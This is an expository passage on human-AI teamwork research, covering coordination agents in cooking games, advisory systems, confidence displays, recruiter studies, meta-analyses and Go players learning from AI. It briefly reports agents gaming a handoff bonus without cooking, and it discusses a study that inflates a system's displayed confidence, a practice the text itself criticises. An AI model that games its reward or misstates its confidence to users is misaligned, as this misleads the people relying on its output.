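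A simpler game shows why both kinds of variety help. Two agents score only if they both reach the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Agents trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with many partners. An agent trained by self-play on many goal positions found the new goals but coordinated less well with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners and positions.

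### Generated partners

A population of 24 saved agents is still only 24 partners. GAMMA, from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans Using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses recorded games to learn how to generate new ones. An encoder network reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarizes the partner's way of playing as a short list of numbers, $z$. A decoder network then predicts the partner's action $a_t$ at each moment from $z$ and the events so far, $h_t$. Training adjusts both networks to maximize

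$$\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over recorded games and over the values of $z$ that the encoder proposes. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second is the KL divergence between the encoder's summaries and a standard bell curve, and β sets its weight. It keeps the summaries close to the bell curve, so that a random draw from the curve is likely to correspond to a sensible way of playing. After training, the designer draws a new $z$ for each practice game, and the decoder plays as that partner.

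Generated partners can blend the habits of recorded agents, but they can't reliably show a kind of behaviour that none of those agents showed. Many may also be useless as partners. A later method, GOAT, looks for the most instructive ones by searching for high regret, which is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the agent in training. A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 120 with the agent has a regret of 80, so the agent has something to learn. A partner that wanders about and scores 0 with everyone has a regret of 0, but a search for the lowest joint score would have picked it.

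Ineffective training partners are a problem in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where a counter separates the cooks and neither can finish a dish alone. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), compares agents trained from the same population in several kitchens. With new simulated partners in an open kitchen, the paper's own agent, TALENTS, scored 842, compared with 470 for a simpler agent trained directly with the population. In Forced Coordination, the simpler agent scored 79, TALENTS 57, and GAMMA, another generative method, 48. The researchers suspect that the two generative methods spent too much training on ineffective partners, with whom they earned little reward and so learned little about cooking. TALENTS makes this worse by training more often with the partners it does badly with.

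### Working out the partner during play

An agent that prepares for every partner may end up with a cautious compromise that suits none of them particularly well. It can do better if it works out what the current partner is doing. TALENTS uses the same kind of encoder and decoder as GAMMA, but groups the summaries of past games into a small number of typical strategies. In training, the agent is told which strategy its practice partner follows and learns a response to each. With a stranger, it has to infer the strategy, using an older algorithm called fixed-share:

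1. The agent starts with equal weight on each of the $K$ strategies.
2. For each strategy $c$, the decoder calculates the probability $p_c(a)$ that a partner who follows it would take action $a$ next.
3. The agent plays its response to the strategy with the most weight.
4. After seeing the partner's actual action, the agent raises the weight of strategies that made it likely and lowers the weight of the others.
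5. It takes a small fraction α of the total weight, divides it equally among all the strategies, and returns to step 2.

Steps 4 and 5 together change the weight of strategy $c$ to

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta}}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(a)^{\eta}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where η sets how strongly each observation counts.

Step 5 gives up some of what the agent has learned so that it can adapt when people change their minds. Suppose η is 1 and there are only two strategies, clockwise and counterclockwise, each of which gives its own typical move a probability of 0.8 and the opposite move 0.2. If the partner makes 20 clockwise moves and the agent never shares out weight, the agent favours clockwise by about a trillion to one. If the partner then switches, the agent needs to see 21 counterclockwise moves before counterclockwise takes the lead. With α at 0.05, the weight on clockwise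 levels off at about 0.97, and three counterclockwise moves are enough.

Li, Shi and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version without the sharing step failed to adjust and earned less in the second half. They also argue that with a truly new partner, the agent will do no worse than the response to the nearest known strategy. That claim seems too strong, because fixed-share's guarantee only limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, and a small prediction error can still make the team deliver much less soup.

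Coordination is harder when the partner can walk out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a burrito kitchen, a more complicated relative of Overcooked, where each cook sees only the 7 by 7 squares around it. Two quite different partners can look the same if they differ only in what they do out of view. The paper's method, Predicting Intention of Partner (PIP), therefore trains the partner generator on the combined views of both cooks, then trains a second generator to produce similar summaries from only one view. A separate part of the agent estimates where the unseen partner is and what it will do next.

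The better generator and the predictions each help a little alone and much more together. With new simulated partners in the open kitchen, GAMMA scored 163. The better generator raised this to 182, the predictions raised it to 183, and both together raised it to 249. But having GAMMA's own network also predict the partner reduced its score to 89, perhaps because the extra task interfered with learning to cook. PIP avoids this by making its predictions in a separate network.

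In Cross-Environment Co-Play, the agent learns to predict the next state of the kitchen instead of relying on a list of strategies. It can do this only if it also anticipates its partner's move. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that they could tell from the agent's internal numbers whether its partner was a beginner or an expert, and that the agent acted accordingly. In one situation, the upper pot holds two onions and the pot nearest the agent holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent drops its onion in the nearest pot, apparently expecting the partner to bring another. With a poorly trained partner, it walks to the upper pot and adds its onion there, completing that soup itself.

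An agent can also learn across several games with the same person. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a record of recent games with its partner and feeds it to a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. The agent trained on records of many simulated partners with different preferences, together with the best reply to each. It starts with an empty record and refines its play after each game without changing its network. Only the first game is strictly zero-shot, but people who work together usually meet more than once, so later games may matter more.

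### Trials with people

In the trial by Yang and colleagues, 66 people played one two-minute game with each of three partners, PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated each partner from 1 to 7 after its game and ranked all three at the end.

| | PIP | GAMMA | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 476 | 356 | 370 |
| Ranked first by | 48 people (73%) | 10 people (15%) | 8 people (12%) |
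| Predictability | 4.83 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
| How well its role complemented the player's | 4.35 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| Overall rating | 5.27 | 3.45 | 3.18 |

PIP's advantage is large and statistically clear on every row. But the game displayed the current score, so people could have ranked PIP first partly because of the score, not just because of how it cooperated.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Everyone played a short game with each of six agents. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and felt it got in their way less. Most of the other agents had trained specifically for the kitchen being tested, while this one had not trained in either. For each game, the researchers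 drew an agent at random from eight separately trained copies, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

In the TALENTS study, 119 participants each played four-minute rounds with three agents in one of three kitchens. Teams with the TALENTS agent scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or the simpler population agent. Li, Shi and colleagues report significant gains in rated fluency and trust only over the simpler agent. They excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by the degrees of freedom in their tests, about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

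The smallest of these trials, *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026), included teams of two people and one agent. Ten people played alone with the agents, and another 20 played in pairs. The paper's method, Influence-Based Team Steering, rewards an agent during training for actions that prompt useful follow-ups from teammates. In Pipeline, a kitchen where the cooks must pass onions along a chain, people scored 251 with agents trained this way, compared to 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, teams of three scored 479, compared to 435 and 423. These were the only significant differences among six combinations of kitchen and team size.

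Rewarding actions that look like teamwork isn't enough to produce teamwork. When Sheng and Paleja rewarded handoffs directly, some agents passed items back and forth to collect the bonus without making any soup, and the average score in the three-cook Pipeline fell from 105 to 48.

In all four trials, the researchers compared their own method with older ones that they ran themselves. Yang and colleagues had to adapt GAMMA and GOAT to a limited view, which neither was designed for. Rankings can change between settings. GAMMA beat MEP with simulated partners in the open burrito kitchen, 163 to 116, but lost to it with people in Pipeline. Three trials used Overcooked or a modified version of it, and the fourth used the closely related burrito kitchen. Some of the methods did well in simulated football or mining games, but these trials don't show whether people would do better with them outside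 a kitchen.

### Scoring well with a partner nobody wants

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) separated team score from preference more clearly. They had 29 people play Hanabi with SmartBot, which follows rules a programmer wrote, and with an agent trained by Other-Play. Participants didn't know which partner was which. Team scores did not differ significantly between the two agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and how well they understood their partner. They generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

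The study is small, so the agents could still differ somewhat in how well they score with people. The preference is much clearer, and Other-Play's method suggests why. Shuffling the colours stops an agent from inventing private colour signals, but it doesn't teach the agent which hints people expect or how they interpret them. In Hanabi, players must act on a partner's hints without seeing their own cards, so not understanding the partner is especially unpleasant.

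Similarly, in the role-switching chess study, people's teams with Maia mostly won, but the people felt little trust or satisfaction. In Sheng and Paleja's trial of three-player teams, participants trusted their human teammate more than the agents in the same game, although all three players shared the same team score. The human teammate may have played more understandably, but participants also knew who was human and usually sat in the same room as that person. As in Ito's experiments, simply knowing which teammate was human could explain part of the difference.

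### Letting the human shine

In a larger game, an agent can lead its team to victory but leave its human teammates with little to do. Honor of Kings is a mobile game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. An agent trained only to win may take the gold, finish off weakened enemies and start fights whenever that improves the team's chances.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, retrained agents to improve their human partner's experience. They measured experience by how well the person achieved individual goals, such as taking part in fights and collecting resources. They first estimated how well the person would do on these goals with the original agents, then rewarded the agents for raising the person's results above that baseline, while still rewarding them for winning.

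With the baseline, the agents get credit only for their help. Suppose a skilled player would normally earn 6 points towards the goals and a novice 2, and that with an agent's help they earn 7 and 5. The agent helped the novice more, adding 3 points compared with 1 for the skilled player, but rewarding the totals would make it look more successful with the skilled player.

Such an agent sometimes has to choose between making its own best move and letting the human make the impressive play. Suppose it can finish off an enemy, which raises the team's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, or leave the enemy to the human, which keeps the chance at 50% but gives the human 1 point of gain. If a win is worth 1 and each point of human gain is worth $\lambda$, the agent should leave the enemy to the human whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.02. The effects of many small concessions like this add up over a whole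 game.

In tests with real players, people achieved more of their own goals with these agents than with the originals and preferred them, though the win rate was somewhat lower. Which agent is better depends on the player, since someone trying to climb the rankings may well want the original, which takes everything and wins more often.

### When score and preference agree

People preferred the highest-scoring partner when it was much better than the others. In Yang and colleagues' trial, teams with PIP scored about 30% more than the other teams, and most people preferred PIP. A cook who blocks the corridor slows the team's soup-making and annoys the player, so fixing that fault improves both score and preference.

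When two AI partners score about the same, other qualities can determine which one people prefer. GOAT's teams scored slightly higher than GAMMA's, but people rated GOAT lower in all six categories. The researchers didn't test this difference, and both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. The Hanabi result is more convincing because people had a strong and consistent preference even though the scores were similar. People probably care a lot about whether they can easily understand a partner, even when this adds nothing to the score.

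The two measures can also move in opposite directions when a machine is strong enough to win without much help, as in Honor of Kings. This can hardly happen in Forced Coordination, because neither cook can finish a dish alone. An Overcooked trial in that kitchen is therefore weak evidence about whether people would enjoy working with an agent that could do the whole job by itself.

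## Advice that people can use

An advisory system makes recommendations that a person, such as a doctor, recruiter or warehouse worker, can accept, reject or change. Its accuracy therefore affects the result only through what that person does.

Team performance here means the quality of the final decisions, minus the person's time and effort. Adherence is how often the person follows a recommendation. High adherence helps only if the recommendations are good enough to follow, so researchers also use the term appropriate reliance, which means following advice only when it is more likely to be right than the person's own judgement. Accepting advice that is right 99% of the time is appropriate even when it turns out to be wrong. Complementarity, which the survey of chess research called synergy, means that the team does better than either member alone.

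### The most accurate system and the best teammate

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue that developers should train an advisory system for the team's results instead of its own accuracy, because the most accurate system may not produce the best team results.

Suppose a person who decides alone is right 85% of the time. System A is right 90% of the time but doesn't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. The person's best option is to accept every answer, so the team is also right 90% of the time. System B is right in 99% of the easier 70% of cases and 60% of the rest, or 87.3% overall, but it shows which cases are easy and which are hard. The person accepts B's answers to the easy cases and decides the hard ones alone. The team is then right in 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.85, or 94.8%, of cases, which is better than the person alone,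 System B alone, or the team with System A.

The example assumes that the person is as good at B's hard cases as at the others, though cases that are hard for a program are often hard for people too. B's team stays ahead of A's as long as the person gets more than 69% of the hard cases right. The example also ignores the person's effort. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one 0, B's advantage disappears once the effort of deciding a case is equivalent to losing more than 0.16 points, because the person has to decide 30% of the cases when working with B.

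The person also has to read B's signal correctly. Suppose they take easy cases for hard ones, and hard for easy, in a share $m$ of cases. They then give up a 99% chance of being right for an 85% chance on some easy cases, and an 85% chance for a 60% chance on some hard ones. The team's accuracy becomes

$$0.948 - m\,(0.7 \times 0.14 + 0.3 \times 0.25) = 0.948 - 0.173\,m$$

| What the person does | Team accuracy |
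|---|---|
| Accepts everything from A | 90.0% |
| Reads B's signal perfectly | 94.8% |
| Misreads B's signal in 10% of cases | 93.1% |
| Misreads B's signal in 28% of cases | 90.0% |
| Accepts everything from B | 87.3% |
| Follows B in a random 70% of cases | 86.6% |
| Reads B's signal backwards | 77.5% |

The person who follows B in a random 70% of cases follows it as often as the one who reads the signal perfectly, but the first person's team does 8 percentage points worse. A company that tracks only how often its staff follow the system can't tell the two apart.

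Bansal and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Let $p$ be the system's stated confidence, $a$ the person's accuracy and $c$ the cost of deciding a case without the system. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses $\beta$. Accepting is worth $p - (1-p)\beta$ on average, and solving the case is worth $a - (1-a)\beta - c$. The person should therefore accept when

$$p \ge a - \frac{c}{1+\beta}$$

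With $a$ at 0.85, $c$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at 1, the person should accept any answer with a confidence of at least 80%. If the penalty for a mistake is 4 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 83%. Below the threshold the person ignores the system, so its accuracy there doesn't affect the team. A developer can therefore give up accuracy on those cases to gain some above the threshold.

Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) to maximize the team's payoff under this rule. They used four real datasets, on credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, and two artificial ones. Their main measure, expected payoff, rose in 10 of 12 comparisons with ordinary training. But this measure counts a right answer for more when the system is more confident in it, so it can rise without any decision changing. The simulated teams' actual payoff fell in all eight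 comparisons on real data. On one credit dataset, the retrained classifier was never confident enough for the person to accept any of its answers, so the person did all the work and earned 0.50 per case, compared with about 0.57 with the ordinary classifier.

A search through every simple classifier on cut-down versions of the data found some that improved the collected payoff, but on the real datasets the gain was never more than 0.007. The argument that a less accurate system can make a better team is therefore sound, but these experiments don't show that developers can gain much from it in practice. The experiments also involved no people, only a simulated human that always knew the threshold and trusted the stated confidence exactly.

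### Updates that break what people have learned

A person can also learn from experience where a system errs, even if it gives no signal, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting it for them.

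The researchers tested this with a game for online workers. In each of 150 rounds, an assistant called Marvin says whether an object is defective. Accepting the answer earns the worker 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong. The worker can instead have the answer computed, which is always right but earns nothing. Marvin starts out 80% accurate, so a worker who accepts every answer breaks even. To earn money, workers have to discover a rule such as "Marvin is wrong about blue squares".

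After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, for instance only small blue squares, and the update improved the team's earnings. For others, Marvin began to make mistakes on objects it used to get right. Because these workers had to learn a new rule, their teams earned less than teams that had no update.

The payoffs make this result rather likely. A worker who always knows when Marvin is wrong earns 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 after it, so the update adds at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, while one mistaken acceptance costs 16. A worker who makes three such mistakes while relearning would need about 240 rounds to earn the money back. The study is good evidence that when mistakes are expensive, an update can do harm at first. The harm could well be temporary for someone who uses the system for years,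 but if updates are frequent, users might never have time to recover their losses.

Before releasing an update, developers can measure its compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, as a developer might when more data arrives. The new classifiers were better at ranking cases by risk but kept only 40% to 76% of the old ones' right answers.

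To raise the score, the developer can give extra weight in training to the cases that the old version got right. This reduces accuracy only slightly at first, but the loss grows as the developer asks for more compatibility. Users may also know about different errors, and someone who never sees elderly patients is unaffected if the system gets worse on those cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the update to each user, and finds that the benefit varies widely between users.

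### Planning for advice that people only partly follow

A plan with several steps can go wrong if the person follows only some of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe what the person actually does as a mixture of two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the recommended policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is what the person would do without advice. In each situation, the person follows the recommendation with probability $\theta$, called adherence, and otherwise follows $\pi_{\text{base}}$. An ordinary system picks the $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ that would yield the highest total reward if the person always followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet pick the one that maximizes $R(\pi_{\text{eff}})$, the total reward from what the person will actually do.

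Their example can stand for a doctor with a choice between a familiar treatment and a new one. The new treatment is slightly better, but only with an unfamiliar second step. The doctor's usual second step would be harmful after it. With the paper's numbers, the familiar treatment is worth 0.50 and the new one, done properly, 0.55. If the system recommends the new treatment throughout, the result is worth

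$$0.50 + \theta\,(\theta - 0.95)$$

| Adherence | Value of recommending the new treatment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

A doctor who follows nine out of ten of a system's treatment recommendations does worse than a doctor without the system. The system should recommend the familiar treatment unless doctors follow its recommendations more than 95% of the time. For the same reason, a strong chess player avoids moves that a weaker partner can't follow up.

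Partial adherence doesn't always call for different advice. If each decision stands alone, as when a doctor picks one treatment for each of several unrelated patients, the best recommendation is the best decision. A doctor who ignores it loses its benefit for that patient but doesn't affect the next one. The recommendation also stays the same when adherence is close enough to 100%. A system that adjusts correctly for adherence never does worse than no advice, because it can always recommend what the person would have done without it.

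In a simulation of when to repair a machine, advice designed as if the operator would always follow it lost up to 13.34% of the achievable reward when the operator's habit was never to repair. When the operator had more sensible habits, the worst loss was about 4%. So the designer has to know what people do without advice as well as how often they follow it. In the model, people follow advice at a fixed rate, but in practice they probably follow it more often when it looks reasonable to them. If so, a familiar recommendation has a second advantage that the model leaves out, because people are more likely to follow it.

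Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where a program recommends a box for each order. The program didn't account for goods that fold or compress, so workers sometimes found that a smaller box would do. When the researchers changed the recommendations for orders that workers were likely to override, overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. In this case the overrides reflected information that the program lacked, so improving the advice also led workers to follow it more often.

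### Overstating the system's confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence. System B's team needs calibrated confidence figures, but people may give them too little weight. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested whether exaggerating the figures would help.

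Participants answered 32 questions with two possible answers each, for example which of two periods a painting came from. They marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then move the marker. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a model of when and how far people move the marker, and used it to choose a new confidence display. If $A$ is the logarithm of the odds that the system gives to one of the answers, the display shows the probability

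$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this is the original confidence. Raising $\beta$ to 1 turns a confidence of 60% into 80%. The system may appear more or less sure, but the answer it recommends never changes.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each of four tasks and showed them either the original or the exaggerated figures. Final accuracy was higher with the exaggerated figures on nearly all the tasks. The researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, where exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for recognizing cities. The gain was statistically significant when they combined the American and British results.

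The benefit was largest where the advice was much more accurate than the participants. On their own, participants placed 64% of the paintings in the right period, while the advice was right for 90%. After seeing a slightly blurred version of the advice, they reached only about 76%. They may have undervalued it from the start, because the instructions listed its accuracy as about 80%. Here, exaggeration corrected for people relying too little on good advice. It would presumably harm people who already rely on a system too much, because it also makes wrong answers more persuasive.

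The participants also got no feedback on whether the advice was right. Someone who uses a system every day would eventually notice that advice marked "80%" is right only 60% of the time, and might then discount all its figures, including the accurate ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study this adaptation, or experts such as doctors. They agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

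It might still be acceptable if it leads to better decisions. The argument in favour is that people consult an adviser to get the right answer, and that every display influences them somehow. On this view, a designer who knows that people underreact to a plain number but still shows one has chosen to let them make more mistakes.

But a probability is often an input to a later decision that the designer can't foresee. Suppose a treatment has serious side effects and is worthwhile only if the patient's probability of having the disease is above 75%. If the true probability is 60% but the system displays 80%, the doctor will treat a patient she shouldn't. The exaggeration harms this patient, although it was tuned to get more answers right on average. The doctor also has to answer for a decision based on a number that the developer knew was false. And the method probably depends on secrecy, because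 a user who knew the formula could undo it.

A designer can pursue the same aim with true statements. If people trust the advice on paintings too little, the screen can show that when earlier users disagreed with advice at this confidence level, the advice was usually right. It can also show a recommendation next to the calibrated figure, such as "accept unless you have information the system lacks". The case for using a false number is weak, particularly in medicine or law, until someone shows that it succeeds where honest displays like these fail. Using a false number would hardly matter in a quiz about paintings if the user had consented to it.

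### Recruiters with a better and a worse assistant

People may also put in less effort when they know a system is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick out candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the candidates' mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

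Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a perfect assistant, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75%, or none. Recruiters knew which kind they had. They practised on 12 applications, eight of them with the assistant, and learned after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the other 32 applications and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

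Recruiters with either imperfect assistant did better on average than those with none, and those with the 75% accurate assistant did better than those with the 85% accurate one. The 75% group also spent more time on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the recommendation less often. Their advantage came mostly from experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better decisions from a worse system, because its staff stay alert.

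That conclusion needs a good deal of caution. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and not when decisions were scored simply as right or wrong. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published regression that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without an assistant, 75.4% with the 75% assistant and 74.4% with the 85% one. His calculations assume that the regression was linear.

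If they are correct, sleepiness can't be the main problem. A recruiter who accepted all of the better assistant's recommendations without reading any applications would have been right about 85% of the time. Each decision was yes or no, so every override either introduced an error or corrected one. To fall from 85% to 74.4%, the recruiters must have overruled correct advice in at least one case in ten. The recruiters with the worse assistant introduced about as many errors as they corrected. Collins argues that the company should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

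Dell'Acqua's mathematical model helps explain the disagreement. It assumes that a person can either rely on the machine or spend effort checking the case, and that anyone who checks always finds the right answer. Decisions are therefore perfect when the machine is useless, because the person checks everything, and also when the machine is perfect. Mistakes happen only in between, when the machine is good enough that the person is tempted not to check. But the real recruiters were right only about 72% of the time when they worked alone, so keeping them attentive helped far less than the model assumes. The model better fits supervising a self-driving car, where an attentive driver can prevent most accidents.

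Collins also points out that the assistants' descriptions differed in wording as well as in the number. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Nobody can tell which of these words, if any, changed the recruiters' behaviour. He doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but he is more confident about the difference in time and effort.

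### Teams compared with their better member

The recruiters fit a pattern found in many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 studies, mostly of systems older than generative AI (programs that write text or produce images). On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them improved on the better one's results when that was the person, but worsened them when it was the system.

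A later analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. They had AI agents search the literature, select the studies and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run includes 420 peer-reviewed papers.

| Comparison | Earlier systems (2024 analysis) | Generative AI (2026 analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

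Converted in the same way as Ito's results, the 2026 figures mean that a team of a person and an AI does better than the person alone about 65% of the time, but better than the better of the two working alone only about 40% of the time. By the earlier definitions, generative AI usually augments people, but the average team falls short of complementarity.

The second figure is less certain than the first. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis tested the system on its own, and these may not be typical. When the researchers left out eight outlying experiments, the figure shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the team, because when the person and the system are about equally good, the team is compared with whichever happened to score higher in that experiment.

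The automated method has its own risks. A second AI agent, from another company's model family, rechecked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude a paper after a full reading, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked samples of 30 papers themselves, but they consider this only a sanity check. The reported benefits over people alone were larger in small experiments than in big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

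Two largely separate sets of studies, on quite different technology, found the same shortfall, which is evidence against the idea that a more capable assistant automatically makes a complementary team. The studies don't show how well people work with the strongest models of 2026, because peer review takes months or years and most of the experiments probably used older models.

In the 2026 analysis, teams did better on both measures when the person and the system handled different parts of a task. When the system explained its answers, teams improved more over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from others in many ways. The result on divided work makes sense, though, because people who have their own part of the job don't check every answer from a better system and so have no chance to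 overrule it wrongly.

### When deferring to the system is better

If a person who overrules a better system mostly makes things worse, one could object that human-AI teams should drop the person. This objection gets stronger as systems improve. In the earlier example, suppose that System B's accuracy on the hard cases rises from 60% to 90%, which makes it right 96.3% of the time on its own. A person who still takes over the hard cases at 85% accuracy lowers the team's accuracy to 94.8%, the same figure that used to be an improvement over B alone. B's signal still correctly shows which cases are harder, but the person is no longer the better judge of any group of cases.

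A team in which the person accepts or overrides the system's decisions can beat the system alone only if the person does better than the system on some cases and can recognize them. The evidence for deferring is therefore strongest in prediction and classification tasks where the system clearly does better alone, the right answer is well defined, and the person has no information that the system lacks. Good examples are judging mathematical ability from a job application and, at least for the amateurs in Vodrahalli's experiment, deciding the period of a painting. In the 2026 analysis, systems outperformed people in decision tasks but were about level with them in creative ones, so the case for leaving people out of creative work is much weaker.

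The case is also weaker when people have information the system lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment at a car-parts retailer where merchants overrode 71% of a system's recommendations. The overrides lowered profitability by 5.8% overall. They reduced it for products in decline but raised it for products whose sales were growing, probably because the system had little past data on those. Accepting every recommendation would have been better than what the merchants did, and letting them override only on the growing products would have been better still. Similarly, people slightly outperformed the program in the fire-fighting game when it let them choose only among its better options.

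To find out which situation it is in, an organization has to test the person alone, the system alone and the two together on the same cases, and repeat the test when either changes. Measuring only whether staff improve with the system isn't enough. The recruiters improved with the 85% assistant but were still, on Collins's figures, about 11 points worse than the assistant alone.

Testing a system is harder once a person no longer works alongside it. Bansal and colleagues warn that a system with a good record can fail in unexpected ways when the cases change, for instance when a hospital starts to receive a different kind of patient. If B's accuracy on hard cases fell back to 60%, its overall accuracy would drop from 96.3% to 87.3%, and no one would be there to notice. One precaution is to have a person decide a random 5% of the hard cases without seeing B's answers, then check both sets of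 answers once the correct ones are known. While B is working well, this lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

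## How players learn from machines and exploit them

In the experiments on advice, people mostly reacted to one recommendation at a time. Over months and years, people can also change how they play. Some adopt a machine's ideas and play better even without it. Others look for its errors and use them to beat it.

Go provides unusually good evidence of how players learn from machines and exploit them, because professional games leave a complete record and superhuman programs arrived suddenly. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling the last empty point next to it. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Leela, the first program of this kind open to the public,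 followed in February 2017.

### Better moves after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chances of winning after each human move with those after the program's best move. They studied only the first 60 moves of each game, where people seem to learn most from AI. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

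The researchers also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that made the whole sequence different from every earlier game in their data, and subtracted its number from 60. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the tenth made the sequence new, the game scored 50. After AlphaGo, professionals left the known sequences earlier. The new moves also became much better, as the estimates show when familiar moves before AlphaGo count as zero:

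| Average quality | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| The move that made the game new | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved people's decisions partly by encouraging them to try new moves. But the direct effect must be small. At most one of the first 60 moves in a game counts as novel, so its extra improvement of about 0.5 points raises the average by only about 0.01. Novel moves also remained slightly worse than the others. Novelty could still matter more if an early departure from tradition leads to positions that players handle better.

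To test whether professionals had simply memorized what the machine plays, the researchers looked at the 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games are already unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the machine's preferred sequence. These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, but a player can still learn a machine's sequence for one corner and use it in a game that is new as a whole.

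### Who gained most

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) estimated the gain from 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in 25,033 games played from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the average human move gave the player a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss shrank by about 0.76 points, or nearly a third.

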